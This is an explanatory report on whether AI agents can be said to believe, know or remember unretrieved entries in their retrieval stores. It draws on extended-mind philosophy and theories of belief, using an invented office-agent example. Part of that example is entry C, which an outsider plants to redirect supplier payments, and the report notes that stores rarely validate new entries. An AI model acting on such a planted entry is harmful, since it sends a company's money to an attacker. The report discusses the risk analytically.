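# Do AI agents believe and remember what is in their retrieval stores?

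## What agents store, how they retrieve it, and what is being asked

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as answering a company's email or repairing a piece of software. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more. Its responses depend partly on its weights, which are numbers set by training and unchanged by ordinary use. They also depend on the context window, which is the text the model can read while producing its next output. This text consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools the agent has used.

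The context window is limited in size, and each new session starts with a fresh one. Many developers therefore add a retrieval store, a set of files, notes or indexed documents outside the model from which the agent's code can copy text into the window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a store as relieving the model of having to keep past experience, facts about the user and unfinished work in a prompt that soon disappears. Here, "agent" means the model, the store and the code that connects them, and an "entry" is one item in the store, such as a note or a passage of a document.

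People readily say that an assistant "knows" a customer's address because a file in its store contains it. Most of the time, that file is not in the model's context window. The subject of this report is whether the agent believes, knows or remembers the address at those times, which matters to anyone who has to establish what an agent knew when it acted.

An invented example will serve throughout. An office agent handles deliveries, refunds and payments for a small company, and four pieces of information matter to its work:

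- (A) a note that the agent wrote itself: deliveries now go to Dock 4;
- (B) a passage on refunds from a staff handbook, which the developer supplied;
- (C) an entry that an outsider planted, giving a new account for payments to a supplier;
- (D) the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which is in none of the agent's files but which the model acquired in training and holds in its weights.

### The path of an entry

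Item A starts on a Tuesday, when the warehouse manager tells the agent in a chat that Dock 2 has closed and deliveries now go to Dock 4. The agent can act on this without a store while the chat is in its context window, but to keep the information for next week, it has to write it to one. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this step formation, and describes the system as extracting what may be useful later instead of saving the conversation word for word. The manager's name and the date may be lost.

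*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes three ways agents decide what to store. Some follow fixed rules, such as summarizing after a set number of turns. In others, the model itself calls a function to save or search. In a newer kind, developers train the model to manage its store.

If the store still contains an older note about Dock 2, it conflicts with the new entry. Hu and colleagues report that early systems had the model detect the conflict and overwrite or delete the older entry, while a later system, Zep, keeps the older entry and marks it as no longer valid. Checks on whether to trust a new entry are less common. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found 200 that deal with writing entries but only 87 that deal with validating them, most of them indirectly, through filters at the time of retrieval.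 Without validation, an entry like C can get into the store. Ding and colleagues warn that such an entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended.

The system also indexes A, which usually means computing a numerical summary of its meaning. The note then goes unused until a driver asks, days later, where to unload. The retriever, the procedure that selects which entries enter the context window, searches the store, ranks what it finds and copies the text of A into the window. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes retrieval as selecting relevant material and returning it to the active context. The model processes the note together with the driver's question and answers "Dock 4".

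A then drops out of the window again. The session may end, or the agent's code may clear old search results to save room or replace a long conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The note in the store stays unchanged. The answer "Dock 4" may stay in the window for a while after the note that supported it has left.

Du puts one step of this loop into an equation, which reads as follows without its time subscripts:

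a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

Here a is the agent's action, x its current input, g its goals, M the entire contents of the store, R the retriever, and π the model with its weights. M appears only inside R, so an entry that R leaves out cannot affect the action at that step. With plain similarity search, deleting an unselected entry just before the step would not change the model's output. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) adds that the store affects behavior through this explicit retrieval term and not through updates to the weights.

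Agents would still need a store even if their context windows were bigger. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall material in the window less accurately as it fills. They attribute this partly to the network's design, which relates every piece of text to every other, so that n pieces make n² pairs. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) point out in *Memory in the Loop* that the model also reprocesses everything in the window at every step, whereas a note in a store needs no further processing until the agent fetches it. Repeated summaries save room but lose detail. Du imagines a user who tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week and three rounds of summary, that instruction is the sort of rare, important detail that tends to be lost.

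### Files that load every time and entries that need a search

An agent can load some stored files automatically and open others only when it needs them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does both, according to its documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*. At the start of every session, it loads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that people write. It also loads MEMORY.md, an index of the notes Claude Code writes itself, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first. The notes are in separate topic files, which the model opens only when it needs the information. Some rules load only when the agent opens a file that matches a given pattern.

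Suppose the office agent worked this way. The model would have the line "deliveries now go to Dock 4" in view from the start of every session if it were on line 150 of the index, but not if it were on line 250, even though the author, wording and disk would be the same. If the index contained only a pointer to a topic file on deliveries, the model would have a clue to where the information is but not the information itself. The puzzle about belief is sharpest for entries that no rule loads automatically, and from here on A, B and C are all entries of that kind.

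Engineers also distinguish A from B in another way. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, usually refers to a system that looks up passages in a body of documents and adds them to the model's input. Hu and colleagues write that RAG has traditionally drawn on fixed outside sources for a single task, while agent memory grows out of the agent's own activity. They add that the boundary has blurred and that the two often share machinery. According to Han and colleagues, designers of a memory system need a policy for what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and when to delete, whereas a system can have a retriever without any of these. By that standard, B is reference material and A is memory. In a shared index, however, A, B and C are all the same kind of row, and a retriever that ranks only by similarity treats them alike regardless of who wrote them.

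### How similarity search works

Most agent memory systems search by similarity of meaning, which Hu and colleagues call the default choice. A neural network called an embedding model turns each entry and the query into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever scores every entry against the query and returns the few with the best scores. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

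Suppose note A has the vector (0.6, 0.8), passage B has (1, 0) and entry C has (0, 1). All three have length 1, so the score is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. Someone asks, "Where should the driver bring the new printer?", and the embedding model turns the question into (0.8, 0.6). Note A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, passage B scores 0.80 and entry C scores 0.60. If the retriever returns only the best match, it returns A, and the driver goes to Dock 4.

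The same person might instead ask, "Where should the driver bring the printer that replaces the refunded one?" The answer is still Dock 4, but the mention of a refund moves the query's vector to (1, 0), closer to the handbook passage. B now scores 1.00 and A only 0.60, so the retriever returns the passage on refunds and misses A, although the note is still in the store, unchanged. A third query, about paying a supplier, might have the vector (0, 1) and retrieve the planted entry.

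| Query vector | Note A | Passage B | Entry C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | B |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | C |

In this small store, A is the best match only for queries that point between about 27 and 72 degrees from the first axis. A retriever that returned the best two entries would find A in all three cases. So whether the agent can find A depends on the wording of the request, the number of results the developer allows, and the other entries in the store, since a fourth entry close to A could displace it from the results.

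Other retrieval methods include keyword search, which looks for shared words, and graph search, which follows recorded links between entries. Some systems combine similarity with how recent or important an entry is. Du observes that a user's words often make a poor query. Answering "Why did that crash?", for example, requires an error log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Some agents therefore have the model rewrite the request before searching, or draft an imaginary answer and search for text that resembles it. Neither technique helps if the agent never starts a search. Hu and colleagues describe this as a silent failure, in which the agent overestimates what the model already has in its weights and may then make up an answer.

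Khan and Lipizzi measured how often agents fail to recall facts they have stored. They gave agents a six-turn task with a context window too small to hold it all, then tested recall of five facts. Without a store, agents on all four models tested recalled none of the facts. With a store, they recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model. The agents saved up to 17 items in a run but searched the store only once, retrieving eight results. Every fact they missed was in the store but not in those results. Duplicate notes were taking up places among the eight, and after the experimenters added a check against saving duplicates, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. The task is small, but it shows that an agent can fail to recall a fact that it saved correctly and that is still in its store.

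### Belief, knowledge and memory

Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs from standing, or dispositional, beliefs. An occurrent belief is active in present thought, as when someone working out a route judges that the next turn is on the left. A standing belief is one that a person holds while it is not active. For example, someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Most of what anyone believes at a given moment is standing belief, so A being inactive does not by itself show that the agent doesn't believe it.

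Knowing something requires more than believing it. On most theories, it must also be true and believed on a good enough basis, which rules out lucky guesses. Nobody can know that the supplier's account is the one in entry C, because that entry is wrong. Access requires much less. A visitor to a library has access to the height of every mountain in its atlases and may know none of them. An agent with a web search tool has access to a large part of what humanity has published, but it would be odd to say the agent knows all of it. A and B are difficult because they seem to lie somewhere between the sleeper's belief about Paris and the visitor's access to the atlases.

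Memory also comes in two forms. Semantic memory, or memory for facts, keeps a piece of information without the occasion on which it was learned. Episodic memory, or memory for events, concerns something that happened to the one who remembers, at a place and a time. Du shows how records of events in an agent's store can become a record of a fact. In the example, three records of a user correcting the date format, on January 5, January 12 and February 1, are turned into a single entry that the user prefers day before month. Note A records a fact, while a log of Tuesday's chat with the warehouse manager would record an event, and an agent could have either without the other.

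Engineers already use this vocabulary, often without meaning to settle whether it is literally true. Hu and colleagues use stored facts to answer the question "What does the agent know?" and the working contents of a task to answer what it is thinking about now. Du goes further and likens the store to the agent's "belief state", a technical term from the theory of decisions under incomplete information for a summary of past observations that stands in for the unknown state of the world. In the classical theory, the decision rule takes the whole belief state as its input, but in Du's equation the model receives only what the retriever selects, so the comparison is weakest for entries that are not retrieved. Han and colleagues more cautiously borrow terms from human psychology as a design vocabulary and warn against taking them as evidence that human and agent memory are equivalent.

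The question also needs to specify whose belief it is about. The model is the network with its weights, and on its own it has D but none of A, B or C. The agent is the model together with the store and the code that connects them, and it is the main candidate here. A single continuing conversation might also have its own beliefs, since A may be in the window of one conversation and absent from another that the same agent is conducting. The company that runs the agent may know about Dock 4 through its warehouse manager, whether or not the agent does.

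### Weights, activations and the store

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems to identify the systems' propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. He describes occurrent attitudes as those active at a given time, and dispositional attitudes as "typically inactive" ones that can be activated. He suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh as it processes a text, and dispositional attitudes in its weights.

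Item D fits this scheme. The weights always hold it, and it appears in the activations when someone asks about France. Note A fits neither half. While A is unretrieved, no activation depends on it, as Du's equation shows. It isn't in the weights either, because they don't change when the agent writes the note or when somebody deletes it. The same weights may also be serving a hundred other companies at that moment, none of which has a Dock 4.

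A still fits Chalmers's description of a dispositional attitude, since it is inactive and the right question can activate it. But A is in the store, while Chalmers suggests that such attitudes are in the network. This difference in location doesn't rule out A being a belief, because Chalmers was describing a network, and an agent contains more than its network. He and Andy Clark have also argued that a man's notebook can hold some of his beliefs, so he can hardly think that beliefs can only be inside a network.

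His paper does not fill the gap, however. He says an interpreter should work out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he adds relevant facts about the environment. In his discussion, the environment helps fix what a state is about (whether "water" refers to H₂O, for example). Counting the store as part of the environment would therefore not make it the place where the state is kept.

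The same gap affects the "thought log" Chalmers recommends, which would list a system's attitudes over time. He notes that a system may have infinitely many standing beliefs, and he considers restricting the log to occurrent ones. Such a log would omit A until the retriever fetched it. A log of standing beliefs would need a rule for which entries in a store to include, and facts about weights and activations alone do not provide one.

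None of this requires deciding whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers proposes a broader class of generalized propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He also thinks that several notions are close to belief and that disputes over which one to call belief are partly verbal. The question about A still applies in this less demanding sense, because it concerns which of the agent's states function as beliefs.

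Suppose the office agent is formatting a spreadsheet. Its context window contains the spreadsheet and its instructions. D is in its weights. A, B and C are in the store and have not been retrieved, but the right query would retrieve any of them. What does the agent believe at that moment, and what does it remember?

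## Comparing the agent's store with Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) contains the best-known argument that a belief can lie outside the believer's head. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and also walks to 53rd Street.

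Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, before he opened his notebook, because the information in it plays the same part in explaining what he does. Inga went to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and already believed the museum was there. The same explanation fits Otto, who relies on his notebook all day as other people rely on memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that information is a belief because it plays this role, and that it can do so from outside the body.

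Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up in his notebook. A rival explanation is that he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. They reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address and then consulted her memory. The notebook is as constant in Otto's life as memory is in Inga's, so mentioning it every time lengthens the explanation without improving it.

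Clark and Chalmers add a third character, Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. They conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and that the difference between his belief and Otto's must lie in the notebooks.

Real agents can have twins of this kind. Two companies could run the office agent on the same weights, with "Dock 4" in one store and "Dock 5" in the other. The agents would send drivers to different docks, and only their stores could explain the difference. So if the agents have different standing beliefs about docks, those beliefs depend on what is in their stores. A critic can still say that neither agent believes anything about docks until the retriever copies the note into its context window.

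### What makes Otto's case a clear one

Clark and Chalmers name four features that make it natural to say Otto believes what is in his notebook:

- Constant use: when the information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
- Direct availability: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts the information as soon as he retrieves it.
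- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether belief requires past endorsement, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories. They also don't offer the four features as a definition of belief. The fewer of them a case has, the less well the word "belief" fits. In intermediate cases there may be no definite answer, or the answer may depend on who is asking and why.

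Small lapses in access don't end a belief. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but he doesn't lose his beliefs there any more than Inga loses hers when she falls asleep. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She still believes what she can recall, though they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to recall it and often failed. By the same reasoning, the office agent would not stop believing A just because its store was offline for an hour.

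Their remark about a Filofax, a paper organizer, sets a stricter test. A Filofax resembles Otto's notebook if its owner rarely takes relevant action without checking it. If the owner often acts without checking it, or sometimes answers relevant questions with "I don't know", its contents are less clearly the owner's beliefs. Clark adds in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defense of the argument, that Otto won't say he doesn't know until he has looked in his notebook.

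An agent might tell a driver that it doesn't know where deliveries go even though A is in its store. Otto doesn't do this with what is in his notebook. One such answer is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't believe A, since Inga could also fail to recall something she believes. If the agent often answers this way, its logs should make it possible to tell why. If it never searched, the store isn't in constant use, and if it searched but got the wrong entries, A isn't directly available. Either failure weakens the claim that the agent believes A.

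### The note and the handbook passage

Suppose that A is in a file that loads at the start of every session. A then meets the conditions of constant use and direct availability almost automatically, because the model processes it at every step, whatever the task. The question of whether the agent believes what it hasn't retrieved arises only between sessions, when the agent resembles Inga asleep. The same is true of B if the developer puts the refund policy in that file.

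Whether an agent uses a searched index constantly depends on its habits. Suppose twenty questions about deliveries come in over a month. An agent that searches before answering nineteen of them treats its store much as Otto treats his notebook, while one that searches before answering only eight is closer to the careless owner of the Filofax. The habits may also differ between A and B. The model learned nothing about this company's docks in training, but it has probably seen many refund policies and can produce a plausible one (thirty days, with a receipt) without looking anything up. *The Library Theorem* (2026) makes the general point that a model with an indexed set of files forms a single extended system only if it consults the files. If it "already knows" the answer and ignores the index, it is relying on its weights again.

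Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, found this overlap when they built Digital Andy, a language model with a store of 58 of Clark's own publications, about 980,000 words. They asked it twenty questions with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, but instructed to impersonate Clark, the model still answered some of them nearly as well, so it must have learned about his work in training. They considered whether this made the store redundant, and compared the model to an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They argue that her memory is no reason to discount the notebook if she acts on what she reads, but that the notebook isn't part of what she believes if she reads the entry and then ignores it. They found signs that Digital Andy did use what it retrieved. For example, only with retrieval did it connect a puzzle called the Dark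 Room Problem with the theory of the brain that gave rise to it.

Digital Andy also shows that direct availability can be fragile. When its makers divided the texts into paragraphs, a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, retrieved the right passage. When they used longer sections, the search missed it, and the model failed to recognize that Clark had a cat. B is more exposed to this problem than A because B is part of a long handbook, while A is a one-line note.

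Automatic endorsement depends partly on the developer's instructions. The agent automatically endorses A if it answers "Dock 4" without checking further. But if a developer told it to treat the handbook as settled policy and its own notes as leads to confirm with a person, it would automatically endorse B and not A.

A fits the feature of past endorsement better than B does. The agent accepted what the warehouse manager said on Tuesday and wrote the note as a result. The developer supplied B, which the agent may never have processed. Once the agent has answered a customer from B, it has endorsed the passage, but that endorsement is not why the passage is in the store. Someone who drops this feature, as Clark and Chalmers allow, can treat A and B alike, but the planted entry C then becomes harder to exclude.

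Entry A comes close to the address in Otto's notebook if the agent regularly searches its store before dealing with deliveries and the search regularly finds the note. Entry B can come nearly as close, since it lacks only past endorsement. If the searches are rare or unreliable, neither entry comes close.

### Fast access without regular use

Khan and Lipizzi show experimentally that an agent can have excellent access to its store but hardly use it. They interpret constant use and direct availability partly as a matter of speed. A store inside the agent's own program returns a result in about 100 microseconds, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer. They argue that only the first is fast enough to consult at every step of the model's reasoning, and so only it is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory.

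In the recall task described earlier, the agents had a fast store of this kind but searched it only once per run. Over twenty runs they missed 18 of 100 facts. Every miss happened when the store held more than ten items and the search could return only eight. Khan and Lipizzi call this "full availability, thin coupling" and do not claim that the store was part of the agents' working memory.

The design partly explains this. The agents had instructions to search when the user asked for earlier information, and the user asked only at the end. The single reading therefore doesn't show how often agents would search if the choice were theirs, but it is evidence that a developer can make an agent consult its store less often without changing the store.

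In a second experiment, the agent's code consulted the store. Two models triaged 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded versions of earlier ones. Before the agent investigated an alert, the code checked the store for a match, with a time limit of 100 milliseconds per turn. With the fast store, the agents never repeated an investigation. When each check took 110 milliseconds, every check exceeded the limit, and the agents repeated an average of 7.2 of the 12 duplicates. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store available, and that the code around the model determines whether the agent consults it and acts on the result.

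Speed matters less for standing belief than for working memory. For A, whether the agent checks its store matters more than how quickly it does so. In the same experiment, copying the store's contents into the window once per turn produced an average of only 0.4 to 0.6 repeats, so even a slow store can guide an agent if the agent's code uses it regularly. Khan and Lipizzi classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory by their own measure, because he needs seconds to find a page.

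### An agent has no skull

Even without his notebook, Otto is a thinker bounded by skin and skull, so Clark and Chalmers have to argue for moving that boundary outward to include it. They accept that Otto himself is then a combination of an organism and outside resources. An agent has no such boundary to begin with. Its developer assembled a model, a store and some code to work together, so the objection that A is in the wrong place has little force.

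Counting the store as part of the agent removes one objection to saying that the agent believes what is in it, but a record still has to play the role of a belief, wherever it is stored. Otto's stomach is inside his skin and contains no beliefs. An agent's billing records may likewise be part of the agent without being among its beliefs.

Critics of the argument about Otto can also argue that the case for the agent is harder to make, because Otto's notebook adds to a mind that already exists. Without it, he still has desires, plans and countless beliefs, including beliefs about what museums and streets are. The office agent without its store is a language model and some code, and it is an open question whether that amounts to a believer. Smart and colleagues say it is far from clear that talk of belief is warranted for Digital Andy, and suggest that skeptical readers think of it as extended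 computation instead. Even someone who grants that the model believes Paris is the capital of France could say that it only reads the information about docks in its store and doesn't believe it.

The charge of "one step too many" gives a way to choose between these descriptions. If the agent sends drivers to Dock 4 week after week, however they word the question, then "it believes deliveries go to Dock 4" explains what it does, and mentioning the retriever adds little. If it answers one wording correctly and says "I don't know" to another, an engineer has to mention the search to explain the difference, so "a reader with a file" is the better description. The strength of Clark and Chalmers's argument from simplicity therefore depends on how reliable the agent's retrieval is.

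Smart and colleagues describe another difference, which they call the agency problem. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, a separate app searched the store and put the results in the prompt, and the model had no part in starting the search. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters. They think models that start their own searches may avoid this problem.

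The problem looks different if the subject is the whole agent, since the code that starts the search is then part of the subject. A model that controls when to search can fail to search when it should. If code runs a search before every relevant action, the agent is less like Otto in how searches start but more like him in how regularly they happen. Regularity matters more to whether the whole agent believes A, because it allows A to guide the agent's behavior.

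### Remembering without believing

Kenneth Aizawa disputes that memory requires automatic endorsement. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, he describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. If memory required endorsement, Dotto would not remember those names, but Aizawa thinks he does remember them. Daniel Weiskopf replied in the comments that Dotto remembers the name but doesn't believe that it is the person's name. He suggested that a memory is an accessible trace of a certain sort, and that a belief also requires the person to accept what the trace presents.

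Aizawa then imagined two people who give identical answers in a memory test, one of whom is convinced that all his answers are wrong. They seem to have the same memory, so trust appears to be irrelevant to memory. Aizawa added that defenders of the extended mind would be making a real concession if they gave up extended memory and claimed only extended belief.

Chalmers said in the discussion that the four features were never meant as necessary and sufficient conditions, and that by "endorse" he and Clark meant roughly "occurrently believe". He agreed that a person can believe that kangaroos don't fly without ever having thought about it, because it follows from their other beliefs. Michaelian (2012) presents the features as criteria for when an outside resource counts as a memory, rather than as criteria for belief in particular.

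Suppose the office agent retrieves A and replies, "There is a note about Dock 4, but please confirm it with the warehouse." The search found the note, but the agent has not accepted it. Such an agent might remember A, in Weiskopf's sense, without believing it. Logs that show only retrieval therefore don't establish belief, because the agent also has to rely on the entry in what it says or does.

### Is a stored record the right kind of thing?

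Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think that Clark's argument goes wrong earlier. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a thinker's mind from its close interaction with the thinker. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, interact closely with it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their account requires certain kinds of causal process, and also content that does not derive from convention. The words in Otto's notebook don't meet the content requirement, because they mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way.

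Clark replies that coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of a thinking system, not to make the notebook itself think. In the same way, a single neuron doesn't think but can be part of a monkey that does. To answer the point about convention, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed text that they can read later. People would readily count this storage as part of the Martians' minds, even though the meaning of the text is conventional.

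The model learned from human text, so its internal states may have meaning only because of human conventions. In that case, D fails the test along with A, and the argument about convention is an objection to AI belief in general. If those states have meaning of their own, the argument doesn't count against A, which is then like the Martians' stored text because the model can read it into states that have such meaning.

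In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher reject the charge of fallacy, but they hold that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents. An office agent that corrected A when a driver reported Dock 4 closed would come closer to meeting this requirement than one that left all corrections to its developer.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people depend heavily on tools and surroundings but denies that this makes the tools part of their minds. Similarly, a historian can't fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If the idea of an extended mind explains nothing more than the idea of a mind that uses tools, Rupert prefers the second, because it is more conservative and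 avoids ascribing beliefs that common sense would reject.

This limits what tests of dependence can show. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines an agent as externalizing memory if it would need more internal capacity to reach a goal without certain features of its environment. It measures this by comparing the agent's performance in that environment with its performance in a copy where no observation guarantees what the agent observed earlier. The office agent might well pass, since without its store it would need another way to keep the dock number. Rupert could accept that result and still say the agent is using a tool.

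Rupert also argues from the differences between external records and human memory. Adams and Aizawa point to regularities in human memory, such as people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, and doubt that similar laws cover people using notebooks, photo albums and the like. Clark answers that processes inside the head may turn out to be just as varied. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that critics have misread Clark and Chalmers as requiring outside processes to resemble inner ones. Other defenders, the "second wave" of extended mind theorists, drop the demand for similarity. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that they hold a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain.

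Both of Rupert's arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to an agent. Human memory is a poor standard for A, because a language model's weights don't work like human memory either. And common sense doesn't clearly favor the narrower view, since people already say that an assistant knows what is in its files. His demand for a better explanation still applies, and reliable retrieval would meet it.

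### Keeping out the internet

Clark and Chalmers say the internet is likely to lack several of the features that let Otto's notebook contain beliefs, unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. So their view probably doesn't imply that anyone with a phone believes most of what is online. Clark says that Google on a phone doesn't count because people don't automatically endorse what they find there, and that a book in his home library wouldn't count either.

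Those exceptions describe many AI agents fairly well. An agent with a web search tool does everything by computer, searches with ease and may accept the first result it reads. Requiring past endorsement would exclude nearly all of the web, since the agent neither accepted those pages earlier nor caused them to be there, but it would also exclude B. Anyone who drops that requirement to count B as a belief has to exclude the web by constant use, direct availability and automatic endorsement. These criteria will exclude most pages, because an agent doesn't consult the same page every time its topic comes up. But they would include a supplier's online price list that the agent checks before every order and never questions. Clark and Chalmers could accept that, since they allow that certain files on a person's computer may qualify.

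## Judging by dispositions and by best interpretation

Clark and Chalmers count the address in Otto's notebook as a belief because of the role it plays in his behavior. Philosophers disagree about what that role must be. Some define belief by what the believer is ready to do, some by how an observer would best explain the believer's behavior, and some by what the believer has stored. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether the agent believes note A, which is in the store all week but reaches the model only when someone asks the right question.

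### Belief as a readiness to act

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed, or ready, to behave in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's formula, on which a person believes P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where P and their other beliefs were true. Stalnaker likewise defines desiring P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true.

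Suppose the office agent's aim is to get goods into the building, and it is ready to send drivers to Dock 4. Sending them there would achieve the aim in a world where deliveries go to Dock 4, so by Stalnaker's formula the agent believes that they do. But an agent trying to delay deliveries would send drivers to Dock 4 only if it believed deliveries went somewhere else. An assessor therefore can't work out what an agent believes without also working out what it is trying to do. For an office agent, the developer's instructions usually make that clear.

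A disposition can exist while nothing triggers it, just as dry salt in a jar is still soluble. The agent can likewise be disposed to send drivers to Dock 4 while it is formatting a spreadsheet. A dispositionalist can therefore accept that the agent believes an inactive entry, because the belief depends on what the agent would do if a driver asked.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) holds that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, and that believing something means matching its stereotype closely enough. The dispositions include feelings and inferences as well as actions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to offer some to a guest, to feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and to be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient.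 In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel takes from Gilbert Ryle the point that beliefs are "multi-track", meaning that they show up in many kinds of conduct. An agent that can only answer "Dock 4" when asked about deliveries has one track, but it would have several if it also printed Dock 4 on shipping labels and warned a driver heading for Dock 2.

An AI agent that has no conscious experience can't feel surprise, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on Schwitzgebel's view, it could at most be a borderline believer. They object that most theories of belief don't require consciousness, and that people could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether the aliens were conscious. In any case, this doubt applies equally to D and A, so it can't explain a difference between them.

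Schwitzgebel also allows excuses. Joe still believes there is beer in his fridge when he is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest, or when he has blacked out. The office agent has an excuse for not mentioning Dock 4 if the user told it to answer without its files, but not for missing note A because someone mentioned a refund. Schwitzgebel offers no firm rule for telling excused failures from others, but he suggests considering how wide the range of failures is and how much those circumstances matter. Failing on one odd wording would matter little for most companies, but a lot for one that mainly ships replacements.

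Some cases fall between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recall it easily, and later only with a prompt. Depending on the prompt, he might be very confident of the number or have no idea, so a middling degree of confidence would misdescribe him. He holds that once all his dispositions are clear, there is no further fact about what he really believes. The agent's case is similar if its search for Note A is unreliable. The agent is confident about Dock 4 when the search returns the note and has no idea when the search misses it, so it would be wrong to describe it as 60 percent sure.

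### Belief as the best explanation

Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall explanation of its behavior attributes to it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this idea in the work of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and illustrates it with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealized human who can discover exactly what a subject believes and desires. On this view, there is no gap between our best judgments about the subject's beliefs and the truth about them. Dennett says that any system whose behavior is well predicted by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that he avoids ascribing beliefs to thermometers by also requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does.

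An interpreter assigns beliefs, desires and the meanings of words together, so one failure may be only weak evidence against a belief. Suppose the office agent has sent forty drivers to Dock 4, then tells a driver who mentions a refund that it has no information. The interpreter can still say that the agent believes A and attribute the failure to a lapse, as people do with a forgetful colleague. But if such failures are common, the search explains the agent's behavior better than the belief does, as in the comparison with Otto, and by Dennett's condition the interpreter should stop ascribing the belief.

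Interpretivism is close to Stalnaker's kind of dispositionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on both theories, what a system believes depends on what it would do in a range of actual and possible circumstances, and that neither theory requires a particular internal structure. On either theory, the agent could believe an entry that nobody has asked about for a year.

### Belief as a stored representation

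Representationalists do require a believer to have internal representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the relation depends on general patterns in how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed.

Note A seems to do well by this standard because it is a sentence in a file, but being stored isn't enough to make a sentence a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that language models have internal representations, and points out that even a mind with beliefs has representations that are not beliefs. The office agent's store might contain the sentence "deliveries go to Dock 7" as part of an imaginary scenario for a fire drill. That sentence is of the same kind as A, but nobody would say the agent believes it. A representationalist also has to show that the agent reasons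 with A and revises it as a believer would, which requires separate tests.

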